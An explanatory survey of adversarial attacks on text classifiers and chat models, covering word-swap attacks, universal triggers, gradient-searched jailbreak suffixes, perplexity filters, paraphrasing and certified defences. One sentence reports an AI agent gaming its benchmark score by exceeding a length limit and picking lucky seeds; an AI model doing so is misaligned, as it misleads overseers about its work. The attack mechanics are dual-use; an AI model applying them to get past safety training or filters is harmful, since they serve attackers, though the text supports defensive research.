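*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. It makes 60 altered copies of a review, each with one word replaced by a near-synonym that fits the context. It then combines the copies that come closest to the wrong label, replaces another word in each, and repeats for up to 20 rounds. This is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews from the IMDB collection, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded 70% of the time on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model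 decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence averages only nine words, which leaves the attacker little to change.

TextFooler, a word-swapping attack by Jin and colleagues, reached similar results with far fewer queries by first finding which words matter to the classifier. The following invented example shows its steps. A classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a score of 0.90 for "positive", and any score below 0.50 counts as negative.

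| Step | What the attacker sends | Score for "positive" | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the original | The whole review | 0.90 | 1 |
| Rank the words | The review with one word deleted, for each of its seven words | 0.62 without "charming", 0.70 without "clever", 0.86 without "script", 0.88 without "film", 0.90 for the rest | 7 |
| Replace "charming" | "delightful", "cute", "quaint" | 0.93, 0.74, 0.66 | 3 |
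| Replace "clever" | "smart", "cunning", "crafty" | 0.64, 0.38, 0.41 | 3 |

Deleting "charming" lowers the score most, so the attacker starts with that word. A list of similar words contains "delightful", "cute", "quaint", "seductive" and "charm". The attacker drops "charm" because it is a noun, and "seductive" because a separate program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning finds that it changes the sentence too much. Neither check requires a query to the model under attack. None of the other three words flips the label, so the attacker keeps "quaint", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "clever". Two replacements, "crafty" and "cunning", now push the score below 0.50. The attacker chooses "crafty" because it keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original, and stops.

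After 14 queries, the attack produces "A quaint film with a crafty script", which the classifier marks as negative. If each of the four main words had three possible replacements, testing every combination would require scoring 256 versions. The shortcut depends on seeing the scores. An attacker who saw only the label would get "positive" for 12 of the 14 queries and would not know which word to change.

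On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut a classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using 166 queries per sentence. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers commonly adapted for classification.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to attack classifiers built from BERT. Because BERT is trained to fill in missing words, it can suggest replacements that suit the whole sentence, which a fixed list of synonyms can't. But it can also suggest a word's opposite, since "bad" fits a film review as well as "good" does, so for sentiment tasks the researchers used a dictionary to remove opposites. They compared this attack with two others on a BERT classifier that labelled 90.9% of unaltered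 IMDB reviews correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (2018) | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler (2019) | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The first row is based on 50 reviews and the others on 1,000, but the fall in the effort required is too large to be explained by sampling. These attacks transferred less well than attacks on images. When Jin and colleagues tested IMDB reviews that had fooled one classifier on another, the second still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

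### Phrases that work on any input

A synonym attack must be worked out separately for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short phrase that would fool a model when placed before any text. They put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each review in a batch. They then used a gradient estimate like the one in *HotFlip* to replace each word of the placeholder with the token that most favoured the wrong label across the batch, and repeated this until the phrase stopped improving.

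Putting one unrelated word in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. On the SNLI dataset, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second from about 90% to under 1%. This happened on all three models tested, including one that the researchers had not used to find the word. The word worked because the models had picked up a known bias in the dataset, where negative words tend to go with contradictions, so the attack also exposed what the models had learned instead of the intended task.

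Such phrases are easy to spot because they carry no meaning, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) explains that the search updates each word separately, so longer phrases come out as nonsense. A 2021 follow-up generated the words together to make them read better. But once someone publishes a phrase, others can use it without the model's weights or any skill. Wallace and colleagues also found phrases that made GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, write racist text in response to harmless openings. A phrase they found on a small version of the model also worked on a larger one.

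### When is a change to a text small?

In the invented example, "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming", and few people would call a script "crafty" as a compliment. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether a reader would still call the review positive. Words have no numerical test for this like the pixel limit for images, because the distance between two words in a model's vocabulary is only loosely related to how much swapping them changes a sentence's meaning.

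In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) listed four requirements that an altered text may have to meet: keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in spelling, and avoid looking altered. Which of these matter depends on the attacker. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who download a pirated document may not care if it looks altered.

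Researchers tested the genetic attack and TextFooler by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors than in the originals in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

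Both attacks had passed human checks when they were new. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of readers' labels for the altered reviews matched the original label, and Jin and colleagues found 92%. These results are compatible with those of the stricter test, because a review can lose much of its meaning and remain clearly negative. Agreement on the label is the better test if the only question is whether the classifier made a mistake. The stricter test of meaning matters when an attacker, such as a spammer or someone spreading a false story, needs the text to keep its message.

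Morris and colleagues next tightened TextFooler's automatic checks until readers agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on single sentences from film reviews, and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. The higher figures overstate the threat from attackers, but the lower ones probably understate it, since checks this strict also reject replacements that a reader would accept, and the attack could only swap single words. An attacker who rewrote whole sentences might do better.

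The re-examination also reversed a published ranking. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, but it had used looser rules about which words count as similar. When both attacks followed TextFooler's rules, the genetic attack succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic attack, however, needed more than 40 times as many queries.

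### Training on attacks

Researchers first tried adversarial training, the defence that had held up longest for image models. Adding attacked texts to the training data gave mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews and found no benefit on new ones, though the model learned to label the added reviews almost perfectly. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues ran a similar experiment, averaged over five runs, and found no significant change.

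Slow attacks were one obstacle to defending text classifiers. Defenders of image classifiers could generate new attacks at every training step, but the genetic attack on text took 43.5 seconds for each review it successfully attacked on one graphics processor, so defenders could prepare only a small set of examples in advance. The character changes in *HotFlip* were quick enough to compute during training. Training on them cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly reduced the error on ordinary news items. The success rate was still high because the attacker searched more thoroughly at test time than the defender could during training.

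Another way around the obstacle was to alter the numbers that represent words instead of the words themselves. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed in small steps along the gradient, as pixel values can. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) introduced this method for text, mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Training this way is fast, but the altered numbers usually match no real word, so the model trains against attacks that nobody can type. *HotFlip* adapted the method to characters, which reduced its attack's success rate only to 87.43%. Neither kind of training guarantees robustness.

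### Merging synonyms

In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) added a step before the classifier that gives every word in a cluster of synonyms the same code. If "clever" and "crafty" share a code, an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for the other. The program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest and gives each word the code of its nearest synonym that already has one. If there is none, the word becomes its own code, which its synonyms also receive. The classifier then trains on the coded text in the ordinary way. They reported that this defended well against three published synonym attacks with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

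Swapping words within a cluster can't change the prediction, because the classifier receives identical input. The defence does nothing against a swap between clusters, a misspelling or an added phrase. The clusters also have to stay fairly small. Jia and colleagues calculated that merging every word with its neighbours, then with their neighbours, and so on, would give 19,122 of 50,000 words the same code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang and colleagues therefore considered at most ten synonyms per word, within a set distance. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) argued that fixed codes were too restrictive, because the model trains on only one version of each text, and instead replaced words with random synonyms during training.

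### Guarantees against word swaps

Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no combination of permitted word swaps could change the label. They used interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Suppose a classifier adds up one score per word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. "Charming" scores 1.2, and the attacker may change it to "delightful" (1.4) or "quaint" (0.3). "Clever" scores 0.9 and may become "smart" (0.8) or "crafty" (−0.1). "Film" and "script" score 0.1 each and have no permitted replacements, and the other words score zero. The lowest possible total is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which shows that the review stays positive under all nine combinations without testing each one.

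In a real network each word is a list of numbers, and the method records a range for each number and passes the ranges through every layer. The ranges include combinations that no word has. If one synonym is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1), the ranges also allow (1, 1). This slack grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained the network to keep it small, by minimising

(1 − κ) · f + κ · u

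Here f is the ordinary loss, u is the upper bound on the loss under any permitted swaps, and κ sets the balance between them. On IMDB, their best network was proved to classify 74.2% of reviews correctly under every permitted combination of swaps, and it classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack. Its true accuracy against those swaps therefore lies between these two figures, which are less than one point apart, a much smaller gap than is usual between attacks and proofs for images. An ordinary network of the same design scored 7.9% under the attack, and one trained with randomly altered reviews scored 35.2%.

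The method lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%, and its guarantee covers only word swaps from a list the defender has drawn up, with at most eight neighbours per word. It doesn't cover added or deleted words, misspellings or rephrased sentences. The method also doesn't extend to large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

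Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the layers altogether by adapting randomized smoothing. Instead of adding noise to each copy before the vote, they replace words at random with similar ones. If p_A and p_B are again the vote shares of the top label and the runner-up, the label is safe when

p_A − p_B > 2q, with q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … )

Each word has a set of random replacements, and so does each of its synonyms. The number q₁ is the smallest share of the first word's set that also appears in a synonym's set, and q₂ is the same for the second word, and so on. If the sets overlap heavily, swapping a word for a synonym hardly changes the copies or the vote. Suppose only two words in a review have synonyms, and the overlap is 90% for each. Then q is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the lead must exceed 0.38, so a vote of 75% to 25% is enough for a guarantee but a vote of 65% to 35% isn't.

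Because the method only queries the classifier, it works on BERT, where it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 91% to 20.1%. As with images, the guarantee is statistical, and like interval bounds, it assumes that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. More randomness also lowers accuracy. On a smaller network, choosing among 100 possible replacements per word certified 81.16% of reviews. Choosing among 1,000 certified 65.13% and reduced ordinary accuracy from about 88% to 67.54%.

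RanMASK, a 2021 method, needs no list of synonyms. It hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text, so that most copies contain few or none of the words the attacker changed, and then takes a vote across the copies. If the defender hides 90% of the words, the chance that a copy shows none of five changed words is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the defender hides 40%, it is about 1%. On AG News, a standard set of short news items, *MaskPure* (2024) reports 91.1% accuracy for RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden. More than half of the items are then guaranteed to keep their correct label when any five words are changed. With 40% hidden, accuracy is 96.2%, but the guarantee covers only one changed word. It holds for any replacement, even a nonsense word, but five words is a low limit, since BERT-Attack changed about 15% of the words in a 43-word news item.

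Work on smoothing for text has continued. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), which seeks guarantees for chat models, cites *SAFER*.

### Comparing defences under equal attack

Defenders had tested their methods against different attacks, with different synonym lists and query limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt eleven defences on BERT and ran the same attacks on all of them. An attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review, try at most 50 synonyms per word and send at most 50 queries per word of text. Defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list. The table gives the accuracy of some of the defences on unaltered texts and under TextFooler.

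| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, attacked | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB (small changes to embeddings) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ (larger changes to embeddings) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
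| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

FreeLB++ is the benchmark team's own method. Like earlier defences, it trains the model on altered embeddings, but it takes 30 steps on AG News and removes the tight limit on the size of the changes. It did best on both datasets against TextFooler, but RanMASK did better against BERT-Attack on AG News, with 49.5% accuracy to FreeLB++'s 41.8%. Even the best defence lost about half its accuracy under attack.

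Earlier tests had made defences look better than they were for two reasons. First, defenders had often trained with the attacker's own synonym list. SAFER scored 46.6% on AG News with that list and 31.8% without it. Second, some defences used voting. SAFER scored 78.6% under TextFooler when it reported each label's share of the votes, but 31.8% when it averaged the scores behind the votes. Small random changes rarely alter the winning label, so the vote is nearly unanimous whatever word the attacker tries, and the attacker can't tell which swap brings the text closer to an error. Li and colleagues therefore thought comparisons with voting unfair, since nobody had yet published an effective way to attack it. The effect resembles gradient masking in image defences, except that it hides a score rather than a gradient. SAFER's guarantee doesn't depend on this effect and still holds for swaps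 on the list, but the 78.6% is weak evidence of how well SAFER resists other swaps.

### How the text contest differed from the image contest

By 2020 image researchers had published and broken dozens of defences, and teams such as Tramèr and colleagues were designing a separate attack for each one. Text models had far fewer defences. The 2020 work on random substitution listed synonym encoding as the only earlier defence against synonym attacks, although Jia and colleagues had published their interval bounds the year before. Like AutoAttack, the attacks in the 2021 benchmark were run afresh on each defended model but followed the same procedure for every defence. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper bounds on the models' robustness, and probably loose ones.

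Shared tools also came later for text than for images, and were less binding. *TextAttack* (2020) collected published attacks in one software library and split each into interchangeable parts, such as the search method and the rules about which changes count. This let Morris and colleagues test whether an attack did better because of its search or because its rules were looser. By then, image researchers had agreed on a leaderboard with a fixed limit on the attacker. Text researchers kept drawing up their own synonym lists, so even proofs of robustness were hard to compare. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with interval bounds, while Ye and colleagues reported 79.74% for the same method. A 2022 paper reported 76.45% for its causal-intervention method, the best result among the methods it compared, but SAFER had reported 87.35% two years earlier under its own rules.

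No team had settled on a limit when researchers turned their attention elsewhere. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a decisive shift from attacking classifiers to attacking the safety training of chat models. Attackers of chat models seldom need to preserve the meaning of an existing text, so most of the work on synonyms lost its purpose. But researchers later used the gradient-guided token search from *HotFlip* and the universal triggers to automate attacks on chat models.

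## Why does automated attack cost more on text than on images?

An attacker can type anything into a chat model, but finding words that work takes a lot of computation. In 2023 the best automated search ran the target model 256,000 times per attack, whereas an attack on an image classifier can succeed after one to five gradient computations. The main reason is that an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with a different one.

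### Small steps and whole swaps

A gradient only predicts the effect of tiny changes. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient on all of them at once, and the loss usually changes about as predicted.

A language model's vocabulary holds roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, with nothing halfway between any two of them. To get a gradient anyway, the attacker represents each token as a row of 0s with a single 1, as *HotFlip* did for characters. The gradient estimates how the model's loss would change if the 1 shrank slightly and one of the 0s grew slightly, but no text corresponds to that change. Swapping one token for another moves the whole 1 to a new position, which is a much larger change than the gradient describes, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

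In the following invented example, the attacker tries to lower the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the reply the attacker wants. The loss starts at 2.0, and the attacker is considering three replacements for one token.

| Replacement | Loss predicted from the gradient | Loss when the attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.5 |

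The gradient favours A, but A makes the attack worse. The attacker has to run the model on all three texts to find out that C is best. Each swap also changes the gradients for the other positions, so the attacker has to recompute them before choosing the next swap. The attacker can't try every possible text, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10^90 of them.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how much the difficulty of searching over words matters by changing the input's embeddings instead. They attacked a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family, moving all the embeddings at once along the gradient, with no limit on the distance. The model began to comply with every harmful request in the test set, after 8.8 gradient computations on average. The method works only for someone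 who has the weights, because nobody can type altered embeddings into a chat window.

Part of this success comes from having no limit on the size of the change. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) attacked embeddings with such a limit. After ten gradient steps, the attack succeeded on 49% of harmful requests with the same Llama 2 model, 72% with a small Qwen2.5 model and 36% with a small Qwen3 model from 2025. Ten steps still takes far less computation than a search over tokens.

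### Weak text attacks and strong image attacks

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks through text and images, using inputs that an ordinary user could send. For text, it tested two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, which could each choose up to 30 tokens in the user's message to make the model's reply contain a particular toxic word or short phrase. With the attacker's tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had any safety training. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA partly to avoid toxic replies. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same three models, respectively.

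The attacks may have failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers needed target outputs that they knew some input could produce, and they found some on GPT-2 by brute force. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket just before the name, it may close the bracket instead. The researchers placed up to a million different short texts in front of each of many passages and recorded the rare continuations, which had a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each attack could find a text that produced the rare continuation.

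Every case had a solution, but ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Carlini and colleagues next attacked three open models that accept pictures as well as text: LLaMA Adapter, Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA. They changed only the picture, using projected gradient descent for at most 500 steps, and the attack succeeded every time. Vicuna had mostly withstood the text attacks, but Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, which are both built on it, failed when the attacker could change pixels. The researchers conjectured that a better text search would also break models without image input.

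### The cost of a working text search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search called greedy coordinate gradient, which adds 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request. The search adjusts these tokens to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer.

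At each step, the program uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 tokens, or 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each resulting text and keeps the text with the lowest loss. The published settings repeat this for 500 steps:

500 steps × 512 candidates = 256,000 evaluations

A gradient computation takes about as much work as three evaluations, so the text search needs about 85,000 times as many operations as one gradient step on a model of the same size, and about 17,000 times as many as five steps. Jain and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. Their budget of 513,000 evaluations covers an attack developed on two models at once, with 512 candidates and one gradient at each of 500 steps on each model. Compared with a thorough image attack of 100 steps and five restarts, which uses 500 gradient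 computations, the text search needs only about 170 times as many operations.

Testing candidates across all 20 positions accounted for most of the improvement. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also tests swaps that the gradient suggests, but only at one position per step. Zou and colleagues ran both methods with the same number of evaluations and tried to make a model output an exact harmful sentence. The new search succeeded on 88% of sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. GBDA never succeeded. Zou and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had missed such a simple improvement because they had been attacking text classifiers, where an attack proves little unless the altered text keeps its meaning.

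An attacker can also reuse one optimised suffix on many requests, which reduces the computation needed for each. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Some suffixes also worked on closed models that the researchers could only query.

More recent timings show that a single attack is now practical. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that running the search separately on 100 requests took 18 to 24 hours for each of three open-weight models on one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor, or 11 to 14 minutes per request. A universal suffix took four to six hours per model.

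Computing time is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to copy the adversarial training that worked for images, because that training needs new attacks for every batch of examples. At 12 minutes each, 10,000 attacks would take one processor about 83 days.

Each step of the search also takes much more computation than asking the model again. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 3.3 × 10^14 arithmetic operations, while generating one more 256-token answer takes 3.8 × 10^12. An attacker could generate about 87 extra answers with the computation needed for one step. If the model gives a harmful answer even occasionally, generating more answers may be the better use of that computation.

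### Filters that worked on text

Soon after Zou and colleagues published their attack, Jain and colleagues tested simple defences against it, including at least one of each of the three types that image researchers had tried: detecting attacks, cleaning the input and training on attacks.

The detector relies on the fact that the search produces gibberish. It measures perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability. For a prompt of n tokens,

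log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. The filter blocks a prompt whose log perplexity is above a threshold T. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.2 and gibberish tokens 0.0001, so their negative logarithms are 1.6 and 9.2. A request of 20 ordinary tokens with a 20-token gibberish suffix averages 5.4. If the request has 180 ordinary tokens, the same suffix raises the average only to 2.4, which might be below T. A second version of the filter therefore averages over each stretch of ten tokens, and a stretch inside the suffix still averages 9.2.

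Jain and colleagues set the threshold T to the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter reacted only to the suffix. Across five small open models, the whole-prompt version missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others. The windowed version missed none. It wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless requests on average, and about 16% when it used the chat model Guanaco to calculate the probabilities. The researchers thought it would be more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look than for rejecting them.

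They then attacked the filter with a search that knew about it. The new search minimised

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where L_target is the original loss, L_ppl is the perplexity of the attack text, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.1, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix at all.

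Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, about one in six ten-token attacks would do both. Five-token suffixes did worse than ten-token ones on both measures.

The researchers tested two ways of cleaning the input. In the first, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the target model received it, which usually removed the gibberish. The second, retokenisation, randomly splits some tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This leaves the text readable but disturbs the exact combination of tokens that the search found. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

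| Model | Plain request | With attack | Attack, then paraphrase | Attack, then retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | Not tested |
| Falcon | 78% | 70% | Not tested | 78% |

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco behaved almost exactly as they did without an attack. Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. The small drop to 88% came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request. On harmless requests, paraphrasing lowered the models' answer-quality scores by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. One cause may be that ChatGPT occasionally answered the request instead of rewording it.

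Someone who has the paraphraser's weights can also attack paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues used the same search to find a text that made a Llama 2 paraphraser output a chosen ten-token attack string word for word. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

Retokenisation was a weaker defence, and in this experiment it raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model's refusal training had covered only normally split text. Vicuna's quality score also fell, from 54.4 to 47.6. The researchers tried to evade the defence with attacks made of single characters, which can't be split any further. These did no better than the original attack against Vicuna and Guanaco, and slightly better against Falcon.

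Adversarial fine-tuning did not stop the automated attack. Generating new attacks during training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mixed in harmful requests that people had written, each paired with a refusal. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when one in every five training examples was such a request, the same rate as without them. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same word in reply to almost everything. These results are weak evidence about the kind of adversarial training that worked for images, because the training data contained none of the attacks that the model later faced.

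Filters of this sort had failed on images, where an attacker could adjust thousands of pixel values and usually get past several detectors at once. An attacker working on text had about 20 tokens to adjust and struggled to find a combination that met even one goal. Allowing more tokens doesn't necessarily help, because the number of possible texts grows while the budget for testing them stays the same.

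Jain and colleagues were unsure how long text search would stay weak, writing that this "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They thought that much better text optimisers would put language models back in the same position as image classifiers. The search methods of 2023 couldn't find readable attacks in their tests, but the brute-force test on GPT-2 had already shown that attacks can exist where search fails to find them. People were also already writing jailbreaks in ordinary prose, which a perplexity filter would not normally flag.

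### Better searches and cheaper attacks

Text search has improved since then. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several faster versions of the method from Zou and colleagues. One uses a small model to screen candidates before the large model runs on them, another reuses information from earlier gradients, and a third changes several tokens per step. Lian and colleagues describe AutoDAN, which combines the gradient with a language model's predictions of which words normally follow each other to get past perplexity filters.

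*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write the search programs. The agents received 33 published methods with their results and a fixed computing budget, then proposed, tested and revised new methods without help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The best published method got 48% of 40 harmful requests past the classifier, and the best agent-written method got 80% past.

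Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10^17 operations, only about twice what 500 steps of the 2023 search used against an 8-billion-parameter model. An agent developed another method on three smaller, unrelated models. When that method was used against a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, the model obeyed a planted instruction in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published method after tuning.

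Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas, and agents that started with only the 2023 search did much worse. One agent ran out of real improvements and began raising its score by lengthening the suffix past the limit and picking lucky random seeds, which didn't help on new requests. All these methods need the target's weights. The attack text also didn't have to be readable, so the results don't show whether it would pass a perplexity filter.

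An attacker can avoid the search over tokens by having another language model write the attack. In one such method, PAIR, an attacking model reads the target's refusal, rewrites the request in ordinary language and tries again. PAIR needs only query access to the target. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a gradient search and a set of prewritten disguises, such as role-play, on a standard set of 200 harmful requests. The table shows how much computation each attack used per request, in trillions of operations, before it had succeeded on half of the requests.

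| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Prewritten disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |

The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the disguises needed less than three times as much. A gradient search runs the target on every candidate, so it needs more compute when the target is larger. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed it only ten steps of 128 candidates, far fewer than in the published settings. A larger search would probably have passed a 50% success rate on the Qwen3 model too, but it would have needed even more compute.

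The ranking depends on whether researchers count steps or operations. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) introduces a score that discounts an attack's success according to the number of steps it takes. By that score, PAIR loses more than the gradient search, which loses 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The number of operations is a better guide to an attacker's hardware costs, because one step of the gradient search can run the target model hundreds of times, while one step of PAIR runs the target model, the attacking model and the judge once each.

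Skilled people often still do better than either kind of program. Zou and colleagues found limited evidence of this in 2023, when one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that their attack had failed to get GPT-3.5 to answer. GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them. Nasr and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2025. They held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 participants tried to plant instructions that would hijack AI assistants. In 29 of the same scenarios, they also ran an automated search in which a language model proposed attacks and revised them after feedback.

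The automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the quickest needed only about 50 queries. That comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The competition predates the agents in *Claudini*, so automated attacks may have improved since.

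Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient search on text too unreliable to recommend, and used it against only one of the 12 defences they tested. On images, simple gradient programs had broken defences far more reliably than anyone could by hand.

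## What does an attacker lose without the model's weights?

An attacker who holds the weights can compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible change to an input at once. Without them, an attacker can only send queries and has to try changes one at a time. How much the attacker learns from each try depends on whether the model returns scores, text or only a notice that it blocked the request.

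### What one query teaches

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a 20-word film review a score of 0.90 for "positive" and counts any score below 0.50 as negative. If its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, one gradient computation estimates how much each of about 600,000 single-word replacements would change the score. Many of the estimates will be wrong, but the attacker can use them to choose which replacements to test.

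An attacker who sees only scores can rank the words as TextFooler does. This takes 21 queries, one for the whole review and one for each version with a word missing. The change in score shows how much each missing word matters, even when the model still labels the review positive.

An attacker who sees only labels can send the same 21 queries and get "positive" 21 times. The attacker then learns that no single deletion changes the label, but not which words matter. In information theory, a reply with two possible labels carries one bit if both are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it comes out "positive" 99 times in 100.

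Counting labels can make up for some of the missing detail. The attacker makes 100 copies of the review, deletes a few words at random from each, and counts how many the classifier marks as negative. Suppose 10 copies are marked negative while "charming" is in the review, and 35 when the attacker also removes it from every copy. "Charming" clearly matters, but ranking all 20 words this way takes 2,100 queries instead of 21.

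Text from a chat model generally gives an attacker more information than a label but less than scores. A refusal sometimes names the part of the request that caused it, and a partial answer shows that a new wording helped. But two flat refusals look the same even if one prompt came much closer to working.

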